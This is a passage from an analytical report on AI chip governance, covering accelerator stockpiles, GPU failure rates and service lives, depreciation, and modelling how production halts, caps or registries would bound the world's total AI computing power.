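Nvidia has also promised to buy large quantities of parts. Its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly because of memory. About $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in the next fiscal year and $88 billion in the year after. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the total had reached $390 billion by late October. According to Manufacturing Dive, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected supply to fall short of demand until at least early 2028.

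Most of those parts have not been made yet, so controls on new production could still cover them. But the contracts could create a stockpile. If a government capped the number of accelerators while memory makers kept filling their orders, Nvidia would have to cancel the contracts or take delivery of memory it was not allowed to use. That memory would be ready for packaging whenever the cap rose or someone found a way around it.

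### Processor dies and high-bandwidth memory

A processor die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted beside it to supply data quickly. Neither can train a model alone, but both are small enough for a company to store in large numbers until it can package them.

Huawei's stockpile is the best-known case. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million TSMC-made dies for its Ascend accelerators despite US restrictions, citing government officials for the figure. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator that year, uses two dies, so 2 million dies are enough for about a million chips, before any losses in packaging. Those chips would add less than 1 million H100e to the world total.

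Huawei stockpiled more memory than its TSMC dies required. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks before US restrictions on selling them to China took effect, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. The TSMC dies would use about 8 million of those stacks. To use the remaining 5 million, Huawei would need dies from elsewhere, most likely from the Chinese foundry SMIC.

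How much of the memory is left depends on which estimate of Huawei's output is more accurate. If Huawei has packaged 800,000 accelerators a year since the start of 2025, the rate SemiAnalysis projected for that year, it will have used up the memory by the end of 2026. If it has packaged 200,000 a year, as the US Commerce Department estimates, three-quarters of the memory would remain by then. Less would remain if the department's figure leaves out chips with TSMC dies.

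A count that started at TSMC in 2025 would have missed all of those dies. A packaging count could have caught them, but only with inspectors at the plants Huawei uses, which are in China. An agreement that monitored packaging only in Taiwan would have missed them too. Where the two counts can be compared, they can reveal the use of older stockpiles. If packaging plants turn out more accelerators than they could make from the dies and memory stacks that have left the foundries and memory plants since the count began, some of the parts must have come from older stockpiles.

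### Why advance notice leads to stockpiling

Buying an accelerator just to store it ordinarily makes little sense. A stored chip earns nothing and loses value as better ones arrive. Performance per dollar has been rising so fast that a buyer who could wait a year would usually do better to do so.

An expected control on new chips reverses that calculation. If new chips will be scarce or forbidden after a certain date, buyers may never be able to get next year's better chip, so current chips become worth storing. Sellers want to complete as many orders as they can before the date. A government that expects its rival to stockpile chips has reason to do the same, even if it intends to obey the rule.

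Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies including Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung because they expected American restrictions. The US government announced those restrictions in December, so buyers had months more notice than the official period gave them. Governments that spend a year negotiating a treaty in public likewise give buyers a year's warning, whatever start date they choose.

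Makers cannot multiply their output at short notice because their plants are already busy, memory is short, and a new fab takes years to build. But with three months' warning, a company could package its stored dies first, assemble servers from memory it had been saving for later products, and move finished chips from its warehouse to its customers. The size of this last-minute rush depends largely on the parts that companies have in store, such as Nvidia's raw materials and Huawei's dies.

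The stage at which a control starts counting chips determines what companies rush to do before the deadline. If counting starts at the foundry, companies hurry to get wafers made, and anything already past that stage escapes the count. If it starts at packaging, stored dies are not exempt, so companies must turn them into finished accelerators before the deadline. Fewer chips escape this way because packaging capacity limits how many companies can finish, but inspectors have to know about every packaging plant. Fewer still escape if counting starts at first sale, though a maker can exempt some of its inventory by selling it to a friendly distributor the day before the deadline.

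Governments can shorten the official notice period by making a rule effective on the day they announce it. They could also apply it to any chip that had not reached its final customer by an earlier date, which would remove much of the incentive for rushing to buy. Either choice would disrupt buyers who were awaiting chips they had ordered for ordinary reasons. The second would also require reliable records of sales made before anyone had agreed to keep such records.

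## How long accelerators stay in service

Once a production control takes effect, the existing stock shrinks only as owners retire chips. Estimates of an accelerator's lifetime range from one to ten years, partly because people use "lifetime" for four different periods.

| Lifetime | What ends it | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The chip fails for good | Over six years for most chips |
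| Economic | Replacing the chip or switching it off pays better than running it | About five to eight years |
| Accounting | The owner's books value the chip at zero | Four to six years |
| Frontier training | Developers stop using that type of chip for the largest training runs | 2.3 to 4.5 years after the type's release |

A chip's service life runs from delivery until it fails or its owner replaces it. A chip can keep working long after its owner has written off its cost and the leading developers have moved to a newer type.

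### Interruptions and dead chips

An annual failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chip-years observed. A thousand chips running for six months make 500 chip-years, so ten failures in that time give a rate of 2 percent a year. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder than calculating the rate.

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes 148 of them to GPU faults and another 72 to faults in the GPUs' memory. The 54 days amount to about 2,400 GPU-years, so these 220 faults give a rate of 9 percent a year. Shilov treats this as the chips' failure rate and expects about 27 percent to fail within three years.

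But Meta counted stoppages, not dead chips. The GPUs in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one can force all of them to restart, even if the chip is undamaged. Some faults clear when the software restarts, and others need a reset or a reboot. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a faster way to resume training, reports that 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs needed only a restart on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73 percent. A reset would fix some of the remaining failures too, so dead chips account for only part of the remainder.

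Meta's interruption rate has also fallen, from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day for Llama 3 to 2.3 in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 155 of the later job's roughly 680 interruptions to GPU memory and 50 to faulty GPU computation. With eight GPUs to a server, those two causes produced about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. Even this rate may count some machines several times, since engineers traced one group of 37 interruptions to seven servers.

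Failure rates for whole clusters are even less informative about chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. These rates would mean losing 30 and 11 percent of the GPUs a year if every failure were a dead GPU, but they also count failures in network links, file systems and software. A driver bug was the leading cause on the larger cluster for part of 2023. The larger cluster did swap out GPUs about three times as often as the smaller one, possibly because its workloads were heavier.

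According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. Many of these failures need repair by the vendor, and repaired machines return to service. If the rates are per eight-GPU server and a GPU caused each failure, the annual failure rate per GPU is 3 to 8 percent, lower than in either of Meta's clusters on the same assumptions.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful comparison because it reports replacements as well as errors. The study covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 895 days, its 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, about 33 per chip, and the operators replaced four chips. In one incident, a control processor on a GPU stopped responding and the user's job failed. The operators cleared the server of other work and rebooted it,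 and it was available again 23 hours after they began.

Delta's 608 H100s logged 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two of the chips. That is 0.8 percent a year, though with only two cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3 percent. Both chips had memory errors that their spare memory could no longer absorb. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100, mostly because an H100 has more memory. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than those in a commercial AI data center. The A100s were busy about half the time, and the H100s less than that.

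| Chips | GPU-years | Events | Rate per year | What the events are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s training Llama 3 | 2,400 | 220 | 9% | Interruptions |
| GPUs in Meta's later job | 6,500 | 205 | 3% | Interruptions |
| Delta's A100s | 1,100 | 4 | 0.4% | Replacements |
| Delta's H100s | 240 | 2 | 0.8% | Replacements |

At a steady failure rate of 9 percent a year, more than half of the chips would still work after six years, and at 1 percent a year, 94 percent would. The rate may not stay steady, however, and none of these studies followed chips for longer than two and a half years.

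### Titan's GPUs over seven years

The best long-term record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. At first about one GPU failed each week, or 0.3 percent a year, which is close to the rate for Delta's A100s. Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that at the peak the machine was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. At that rate, Titan would have lost 23 percent of its GPUs in a year.

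The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carries the GPU, and the chip itself was sound. Heat made the problem worse. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom, so GPUs near the top ran hotter and failed sooner. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95 percent of GPUs in the coolest third of the machine survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90 percent in the best-cooled positions and above 60 percent in the worst.

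Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, count 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Few of the GPUs installed later failed. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the original survival study, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, so the average failure rate was about 4 percent a year. The rate would be slightly higher for the older GPUs alone, and it would also have been higher if Oak Ridge had not removed thousands of GPUs that Nvidia expected to fail.

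*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a much more pessimistic assumption, also based on Titan, that 30 percent of computing hardware wears out each year. This is the inverse of 2.8 years, the average time that Titan's GPUs are supposed to have lasted before failing. At that rate Titan would have lost about 5,600 GPUs a year, more than the older batch lost in its whole service. The average probably leaves out the large majority of GPUs, which never failed.

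The Titan supercomputer is an imperfect guide to how long today's accelerators will last, because they draw far more power than its GPUs did. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and no chip with that power draw has yet been in use for six years. Still, Titan lost only about 4 percent of its GPUs a year despite a serious hardware defect. A better-made card might last well beyond six years, though a bad batch of parts could still ruin many chips at once.

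### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Many articles about the AI industry give a much shorter physical life. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses "have converged" on one to three years. The post's only evidence for physical wear comes from an unnamed Google architect, who believed that heavily used GPUs survive one to two years, or three at most.

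The architect's remark reached the press through Shilov's article for Tom's Hardware, which took it from a Twitter post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. Shilov wrote that the outlet could not verify the architect's name or fully trust the claim, but thought it had merit because the chips run so hot. Goedecke found that the post showed part of an interview, and that similar posts from the same account credited Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. In the interview, the architect gave an opinion ("I think the lifespan will be three years at most") but no failure data.

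The apparent convergence therefore rests on one person's guess, probably a paid one. The guess also fits badly with the measurements. If GPUs lasted one to two years, most of Delta's 448 A100s should have failed within 895 days, but the operators replaced four. Google has said it runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. In February 2026 the head of Amazon Web Services said the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Executives have an interest in making their equipment sound durable, and Amazon could be replacing individual GPUs inside its servers. Goedecke acknowledges that possibility but still considers these statements better evidence than an unsourced post.

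Kshirsagar also makes an economic argument that doesn't rely on the architect. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100, so an owner might scrap a three-year-old chip that still works. Whether scrapping it makes sense depends on how much the owner can still earn from it.

### When replacing a working chip pays

The owner has already paid for the chip, so the purchase price no longer matters. It is worth running as long as

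rental income > electricity + upkeep

If an A100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 700 watts and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs about 6 cents an hour. If space, staff and repairs add 10 cents an hour, the owner should keep the chip running at any rent above about 16 cents an hour.

Second-hand prices imply that buyers expect a chip to earn more than the running costs it must cover to stay in use. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found used A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory on eBay for about $1,900 in March 2026, 84 percent below their original price. A buyer who plans to rent one out 80 percent of the time for two years, or about 14,000 hours, needs to earn about 14 cents an hour to recover the purchase price. With running costs added, the buyer would need to charge around 30 cents an hour, nearly twice the running costs alone.

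The V100, Nvidia's previous data-center generation, sold for $60 in bulk. A buyer could recover that in a year by earning less than a cent an hour above running costs. That price suggests the V100 is near the end of its economic life about eight years after release. The chips still work, however, and *DumpsterCluster* describes a cluster of them that runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

An owner who has run out of electricity or space has a harder decision, because a new chip can go in only if old ones come out. By a comparison that Goedecke cites, Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. Replacing two A100s with one B100 therefore adds the work of three A100s without using more power. Suppose the new chip costs $37,200, Epoch AI's estimate of the average price of the similar B200 in early 2025, and that the owner rents it out for 35,000 hours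 over five years. Its price then comes to $1.06 an hour. If an A100's worth of work rents for *r* dollars an hour, the swap pays when

3*r* > $1.06

or when *r* is above about 35 cents. The threshold would be higher if the owner expected rents to fall over those five years.

When an A100 rents for 20 cents an hour, no one gains by replacing it or switching it off. At 50 cents, an owner short of power would do better to replace it, but someone with power to spare could buy it and run it at a profit. High rents therefore push old chips out of crowded data centers while making them worth running elsewhere, and moving them doesn't change the world's total computing power.

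Owners of the slightly newer Hopper chips have even less reason to switch them off, because rental prices for those chips have risen as long-term contracts come up for renewal.

Supercomputing centers, which don't rent out their chips, also tend to keep them for about six years or more. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reported Titan's retirement when its components were seven years old. A month earlier, Titan was still the twelfth-fastest computer in the world. Goedecke thinks it could have kept running, but the laboratory had a better use for the money and staff in its successor, Summit. Summit ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. At France's Jean Zay supercomputer, GPUs spend five to six years in intensive use, busy 85 to 94 percent of the time. Operators then move them to lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment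 of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which assumes a total service life of ten years.

### Depreciation and the dispute over it

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life. If the owner depreciates a $30,000 accelerator evenly, the annual expense is $5,000 over six years or $10,000 over three. Choosing the longer period raises reported profits in the early years without changing how much cash the company has spent.

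SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (November 2025) gave the depreciation period as six years for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, five for Lambda and four for Nebius. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius specialize in renting out AI chips. The figure for Amazon was incomplete, because the company had cut the period to five years for some of its servers from January 2025, according to its annual report for 2024. Until 2020, Amazon used three years for all its servers.

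The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the big technology companies that same month of stretching these periods to inflate their profits. He called this "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports a reply from analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at its release. They added that running finished models often doesn't require the latest hardware, and that Chinese buyers would take old chips.

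SiliconANGLE mostly agrees with the companies. It describes a chip that is used to train large models for two years, to answer users' queries for the next two, and for less urgent work in years five and six. But it expects the large cloud companies to settle on five years because new chips now arrive so quickly. Many of the companies it discusses sponsor or buy research from its publisher, which is a reason for some caution.

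Burry could be right about the profits even if he is wrong about when the chips will stop running. If a chip loses most of its value in three years, a company that depreciates it over six has overstated its early earnings. But the chip can still perform as many operations per second as when it was new, so a used A100 that has lost 84 percent of its price has the same capacity in H100e as before. Writing a chip off early also removes one reason to get rid of it, because every later year of use adds income with no depreciation to set against it.

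### How long a chip trains the largest models

Epoch AI measured how long each type of chip stays in use for the largest training runs. It counted the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last "frontier" model trained on it. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was one of the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

The analysis excludes any chip type that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. Among types released since the V100, 95 percent of the gaps between consecutive frontier models trained on the same type were seven months or less. Five types from the V100 onward remained, with a median service life of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven earlier types had a median of 2.6 years, but each had trained only about two frontier models, compared with about nine for the newer types.

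Five is a small sample, and the exclusion may bias the result downward because a type that developers are still using after five years would not appear in the sample. Publication delays bias the result upward, since a model often comes out weeks or months after its training ends. The researchers also could not identify the chips used to train some frontier models, though they expect this to have little effect.

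Frontier life is measured from the date Nvidia or Google releases a chip type, so an individual chip usually spends less time at the frontier than the median. Nvidia, for example, made the A100 from 2020 to 2024. A buyer who takes delivery two years after a type's release gets 1.9 years of a 3.9-year frontier life.

Developers switch to newer chips because they train a larger model sooner and with less electricity, but the older chips can still do everything they did before. Among the wider set of notable models, some types of chip were still used for training up to 6.5 years after release. An agreement that forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations has to treat any chip that still works as able to contribute to a forbidden run.

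### The range to use for a production control

Five to eight years is a reasonable range for service life while new chips remain freely available. The lower end fits an owner who is short of power and replaces chips once they are fully depreciated. Titan and Google's old TPUs support the upper end. A few chips will fail in their first year, and others will still be running after ten. Most of the world's stock is less than two years old, so any figure for Blackwell or the later Hoppers is a forecast.

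A cap on production would lengthen service lives. An owner replaces two A100s with one B100 when the extra income can cover the B100's price. If the cap makes new chips scarce, their price rises and fewer replacements are profitable. If no new chips are for sale, the owner can't put the A100s' electricity to better use in newer chips, and should run the A100s until their income falls below 16 cents an hour. Their income also takes longer to fall that far, because demand for computing keeps growing while supply does not, which raises rents.

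Repair becomes more attractive for the same reason. Titan's operators faced a shortage when their GPUs began to fail, since Nvidia no longer made that model. Oak Ridge eventually obtained about 9,500 replacements, roughly half of the machine's GPUs, and kept the other 9,188 in service although they were failing more often. Zimmer and colleagues then changed the scheduling software to steer the largest jobs toward the newer GPUs and leave smaller jobs on the unreliable ones. Oak Ridge would presumably have discarded the old GPUs if it had had plenty of spares.

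Owners could also run their chips cooler or at lower power, which would probably make the chips last longer, though scarcity might equally lead owners to run every chip harder. Retired chips, including V100s that now sell for $60, could return to service unless someone had verified their destruction.

A cap could shorten service lives instead of extending them if owners had to destroy an old chip to get permission for a new one. They would then scrap working A100s as soon as the better chip was worth its price. Without such a rule, seven to ten years is a more realistic range under a tight cap, and an estimate of how long the existing stock will last should allow for some chips running longer.

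## How long a production control takes to bound total compute

If governments had frozen chip production at its September 2026 rate, the world's AI computing power would have kept growing for about five years, to more than four times its size that month. The total stops growing only when retirements catch up with production, and few chips retire at first because most of the stock is under two years old.

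### The model

The model applies the bookkeeping introduced earlier one year at a time:

next year's stock = this year's stock + new chips − retirements

Retirements require an assumption about how long chips last.

Suppose every chip lasts exactly *L* years and a cap allows *C* new chips a year. After *L* years, every chip made before the cap has retired, and the chips in service are those made in the last *L* years:

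ceiling = *C* × *L*

If production is capped at 10 million H100e a year and chips last five years, the total stock reaches 50 million H100e after five years and stays there. If chips last eight years, it reaches 80 million after eight.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which forecasts the world's computing power, includes a scenario in which production stays at the equivalent of about five million Blackwell chips a year and the chips stop improving. Total computing power levels off around 2033 at about seven times yearly production, as it would if each chip lasted seven years. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, that ceiling is about 88 million H100e, roughly twice what companies had sold by September 2026.

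Real chips do not all retire at the same age. An alternative is to assume that owners retire a constant fraction *d* of the stock each year, whatever the age of the chips. The stock *S* then changes by *C* − *d* × *S* a year, so it stops changing when *S* equals *C*/*d*. Starting from a stock of *S0*, the stock after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *S0* · exp(−*dt*) + (*C*/*d*)(1 − exp(−*dt*))

The term with *S0* represents the old chips that remain, and the rest of the formula represents the new ones. If chips last five years on average, *d* is 0.2 and the ceiling is again 5*C*, but the total approaches it only gradually and never reaches it.

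The two versions differ most in the early years. Starting from today's young stock, 18 percent of chips retire in the first year with a constant rate of 0.2, and 1.5 percent with a fixed life of five years. Titan, which had defective cards, lost about 4 percent of its GPUs a year, and Delta's operators replaced less than 1 percent. The fixed life therefore fits the first few years better, and the worked cases below use it. The constant rate is more realistic for the final years, when a few old chips remain in use. Five years is at the short end of the likely range for service life, so these cases probably underestimate how long a production control takes to bound total compute.

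### A halt, a cap and a registry

The calculation starts from a stock of 40 million H100e in September 2026, after years in which sales grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that growth rate, companies were selling about 37 million H100e a year by the end of that month, but had sold only about 25 million over the previous twelve months because sales rose throughout the year.

Three hypothetical controls begin at that moment. A halt ends all production. A cap holds production at 37 million H100e a year. A registry records every new chip but does not limit production, which keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. In each case, nobody declares any older chips, so all of them are uncounted.

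| Years after the start | Old chips, also the total under a halt | Total with a cap | Total with a registry | Uncounted share, cap | Uncounted share, registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 39 million | 76 million | 100 million | 52% | 39% |
| 2 | 38 million | 112 million | 250 million | 34% | 15% |
| 3 | 34 million | 145 million | 625 million | 23% | 5% |
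| 4 | 24 million | 172 million | 1.6 billion | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 185 million | 3.9 billion | 0% | 0% |

After a halt, about 85 percent of the stock remains three years later and 61 percent after four. A chip is still running after *t* years if it was younger than *L* − *t* when the halt began. With past growth of *g* a year, the share of the stock that young is

share left = (1 − *g*^−(*L*−*t*)) / (1 − *g*^−*L*)

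At *t* = 3, the chips still in use are those that were under two years old at the start. Their share of the original stock is (1 − 1/2.5²)/(1 − 1/2.5⁵), or about 0.84/0.99, which is 85 percent. The last 61 percent of the stock retires during the fifth year, because those chips were all made in the year before the halt. Actual retirements would be more spread out.

The average chip in this stock is about one year old and has four years left. If owners kept using their chips as heavily as before, the stock would do more than three times as much computing after the halt as all AI chips did before it.

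The cap lets the total grow about 4.6-fold, to 185 million H100e, and most of the growth comes early. The total nearly doubles in the first year, when 37 million H100e arrive and fewer than 1 million retire. Lawmakers might well set the cap at the previous twelve months' sales instead, since they would already have that figure. That cap, 25 million a year, would limit the total to 125 million, about three times the starting stock.

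Even then, a developer could keep growing under a ceiling on the world's total by acquiring a larger share of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-center AI chips. If a company's share rose from 10 to 40 percent while the total rose from 40 million to 185 million, its computing power would increase about 18-fold. Epoch AI expects the leading labs to take a larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on total production, and a cap would slow them much more than it would today.

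With only a registry, the old chips fall to about 5 percent of the stock in three years. The last rows of that column assume that production grows almost a hundredfold in five years, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast. But past sales show the same effect over shorter periods. Based on Epoch AI's sales table, a registry opened at the end of September 2023 would have missed about 1 million H100e. Two years later, those chips would have made up 6 percent of everything sold by then, even if none had been retired. By September 2026, their share would have been between 2 and 4 percent, depending on how many early chips the table leaves out. The share fell faster than in the model because sales grew about sixfold in 2023.

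While sales more than double each year, the timing of old chips' retirement has little effect on total compute. After a halt in production, only retirements change the total.

### Growth dilutes the old chips, and a cap stops the dilution

Three years after the start, old chips make up 5 percent of the world's computing power under the registry, 23 percent under the cap and 100 percent under the halt. The old chips total 34 million H100e in all three cases, so the shares differ only because different numbers of new chips have been added.

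The more strictly a control limits new chips, the larger the share of the world's computing power that is missing from its records. The absolute amount missing would probably be larger too, since owners keep old chips longer when they can't buy new ones. A government that wants both a tight cap and a nearly complete registry therefore can't rely on growth in the chip stock to complete the registry.

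Few proposals face this problem, because few include a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that six would track chip production but only two would cap it. One of the two is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also orders a search for existing chips. The other is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which governments would divide a production quota among their chipmakers and license output above set thresholds. It is modeled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's coordination of oil output. According to the comparison, it includes none of the listed methods for finding hidden chips. The proposal promises to reduce the hardware available for unmonitored training runs. There would be less than under unrestricted growth, but the amount would not fall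 on the first day, and under the worked cap most of that hardware would still be running three years later.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more explicit about the limits of controlling the flow of new chips. It discusses a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy up advanced chips and resell them or rent out access to them at a chosen pace. The reserve would slow AI progress but not reverse it, because total computing power would keep rising, access to existing computing power would not change, and developers could keep improving their algorithms and data.

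Dilution also applies to safeguards that manufacturers build into new chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies one such design and warns that many recent chips without it would remain after it became mandatory. If those chips were the 40 million H100e of September 2026, they would make up 5 percent of the total after three years with continued growth and 23 percent with production frozen, the same shares as for the registry and the cap.

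### The cap that would hold the total steady

To keep the total at 40 million H100e, a cap can allow only as many new chips each year as retire. If chips last five years, the allowance is 0.6 million H100e in the first year, 1.6 million in the second, 3.9 million in the third, 9.7 million in the fourth and 24 million in the fifth. It then drops back to 0.6 million and the cycle repeats, because each batch of replacements also retires after five years. These swings would be hard for chipmakers to plan around.

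A constant allowance is more practical. The ceiling formula sets it at 40 million divided by five years, or 8 million H100e a year, about 22 percent of the rate at the start. But new chips would outnumber retirements for more than three years, so the total would climb to about 58 million before returning to 40 million in the fifth year. A treaty meant to prevent growth would therefore allow almost 50 percent growth first if it set this cap. If owners instead retired a constant fifth of the stock each year, the same cap would hold the total steady from the first day. The outcome depends heavily on retirement figures, which nobody yet has for the newest chips.

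The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cut chip production sharply at first, even though it allows replacement and "modest expansion". If modest expansion means 10 percent a year, the total could rise to 44 million H100e in the first year. Existing chips would still supply more than 39 million of that, so factories could make only about 4.6 million, an eighth of their rate at the start. Because the stock is so young, few chips need replacing, and almost any limit tied to replacement would initially come close to halting production.

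Such a limit would also leave a lot of factory capacity idle. If the agreement collapsed, plants capped at 8 million H100e could return to their old rate of 37 million a year and nearly double the stock in twelve months. Scher and colleagues want production limits partly to stop countries from building up excess manufacturing capacity before they withdraw. Existing plants are harder to deal with. A ceiling would be safer if chipmakers closed or converted the idle ones, since a new fab takes years to build, but those changes would be much harder to reverse if governments later wanted more chips.

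### Longer lives and slower growth

Chip lifetime affects these results more than anything else in the model. In this table, the past growth rate is still 2.5 times a year and the cap holds production at its starting rate, as before.

| Life of a chip | Ceiling, relative to the starting stock | Left 3 years after a halt | Left 5 years after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.9 times | 0% | 0% |
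| 5 years | 4.6 times | 85% | 0% |
| 8 years | 7.3 times | 99% | 94% |
| 10 years | 9.2 times | Over 99% | 99% |

Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years. If chips lasted three years, a halt in production would eliminate the whole stock within three years. A life that short is unlikely, especially once new chips are scarce. If chips lasted eight years, a halt that began in September 2026 would barely reduce total compute before 2031.

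The 3.9-year median for frontier training would be misleading here, because developers switch to better chips when they go on sale, and there would be no better chips after a halt.

The results are weaker but still hold if chips retire at many different ages. If 4 percent of chips also failed at random each year, as on Titan, about three-quarters of the stock would remain three years after a halt, instead of 85 percent. With the constant retirement rate of 0.2 a year, only 55 percent would remain after three years, but the rest would retire slowly, with 37 percent left after five years and 14 percent after ten. At that rate, total compute under the cap of 37 million H100e would also take much longer to reach its ceiling, and would still be about a tenth below it after ten years.

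In the model, past sales growth determines how young the stock is, and future growth determines how quickly new chips dilute it. If sales had grown only 1.5-fold a year, more of the stock would be old, and 64 percent would remain three years after a halt. Under the same assumption, capping production at the current rate would let the total grow 2.3-fold instead of 4.6-fold, because the existing stock would be larger relative to a year's output.

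Future growth is less certain than past growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that problems in chip production are unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030 if investment continues, but it treats continued investment as a major uncertainty. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, expected the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027. At that pace, old chips would still make up about 7 percent of the total after three years of a registry. If growth in sales slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year as soon as the registry opened, they would make up about 14 percent. If sales stopped growing, which a slump in the AI industry could cause, they would make up 23 percent, the same as under the cap.

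### Chips in the pipeline

The stock so far includes every chip sold, running or not. If 8 million of the 40 million H100e were still in transit or awaiting installation, the installed base was 32 million and would grow by a quarter after the factories closed. If the longer delay left 14 million waiting, it would grow by more than half. A halt that applied only at the fab could add more, because Nvidia could still finish and sell the roughly 3 million H100e in its inventory. For the first several months, an observer who watched data centers instead of factories might conclude that the halt had failed.

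Delay before the control begins matters far more. If governments had opened negotiations in September 2026 and started their control a year later, the stock left outside it would have been 100 million H100e instead of 40 million. The extra 60 million is nearly four times the amount that would retire in the first four years after an immediate halt. A government would therefore usually do better to start a crude production count now than a refined one next year.

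### Caps on chips and caps on computing power

The cap in the worked example limits computing power, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). A limit on the number of chips would be simpler to check but much weaker, since chipmakers could stay within it while making each chip more powerful.

AI 2027 divides its forecast growth into 1.65-fold a year from making more chips and 1.35-fold from making better ones. A cap on the number of chips prevents only the first kind. If the number of chips made each year stayed at the September 2026 rate, but each year's chips were 1.35 times as powerful as the last, total compute would reach about 430 million H100e after five years, compared with 185 million under the H100e cap. It would then keep growing 35 percent a year, so a cap on the number of chips would not bound total compute as long as chips kept improving.

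Chips have recently improved faster than that. In the year to September 2025, companies sold 1.5 times as many chips as in the year before, with three times the total computing power, so the average chip was twice as powerful. If a cap had held sales to the earlier year's 6.8 million chips, companies selling the later year's mix of models would still have sold about 7.7 million H100e, twice as much as the year before.

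The mix of chips would also have changed, because a maker that may sell only a fixed number has a strong reason to drop its weakest models. If all 6.8 million had been Blackwells, they would have come to about 17 million H100e, far more than the 11.6 million that companies sold without any cap. Nobody could have made that many Blackwells in 2025, so this is an upper limit. Epoch AI found that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their total computing power doubled, a gain of about 21 percent per chip.

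A cap on the number of chips also has to define what counts as one chip. If the rule counts packages, makers will put more dies in each package than the two in Blackwell.

Capping H100e fixes most of this with little extra work. Inspectors would record each chip's type anyway, so the only added step is to multiply the number of each type by its rated speed. But H100e measures only arithmetic. By Li's index, each H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents in one year, and a cap on H100e wouldn't have prevented that gain. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They would allow unmonitored clusters no more than 16 H100e and no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and would also restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips.

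Better software can also raise the output of a fixed stock of chips, as it reportedly has with the A100. A limit on hardware therefore caps how much arithmetic the world can do, but the amount of useful AI work can keep rising.

### Is the gap only temporary?

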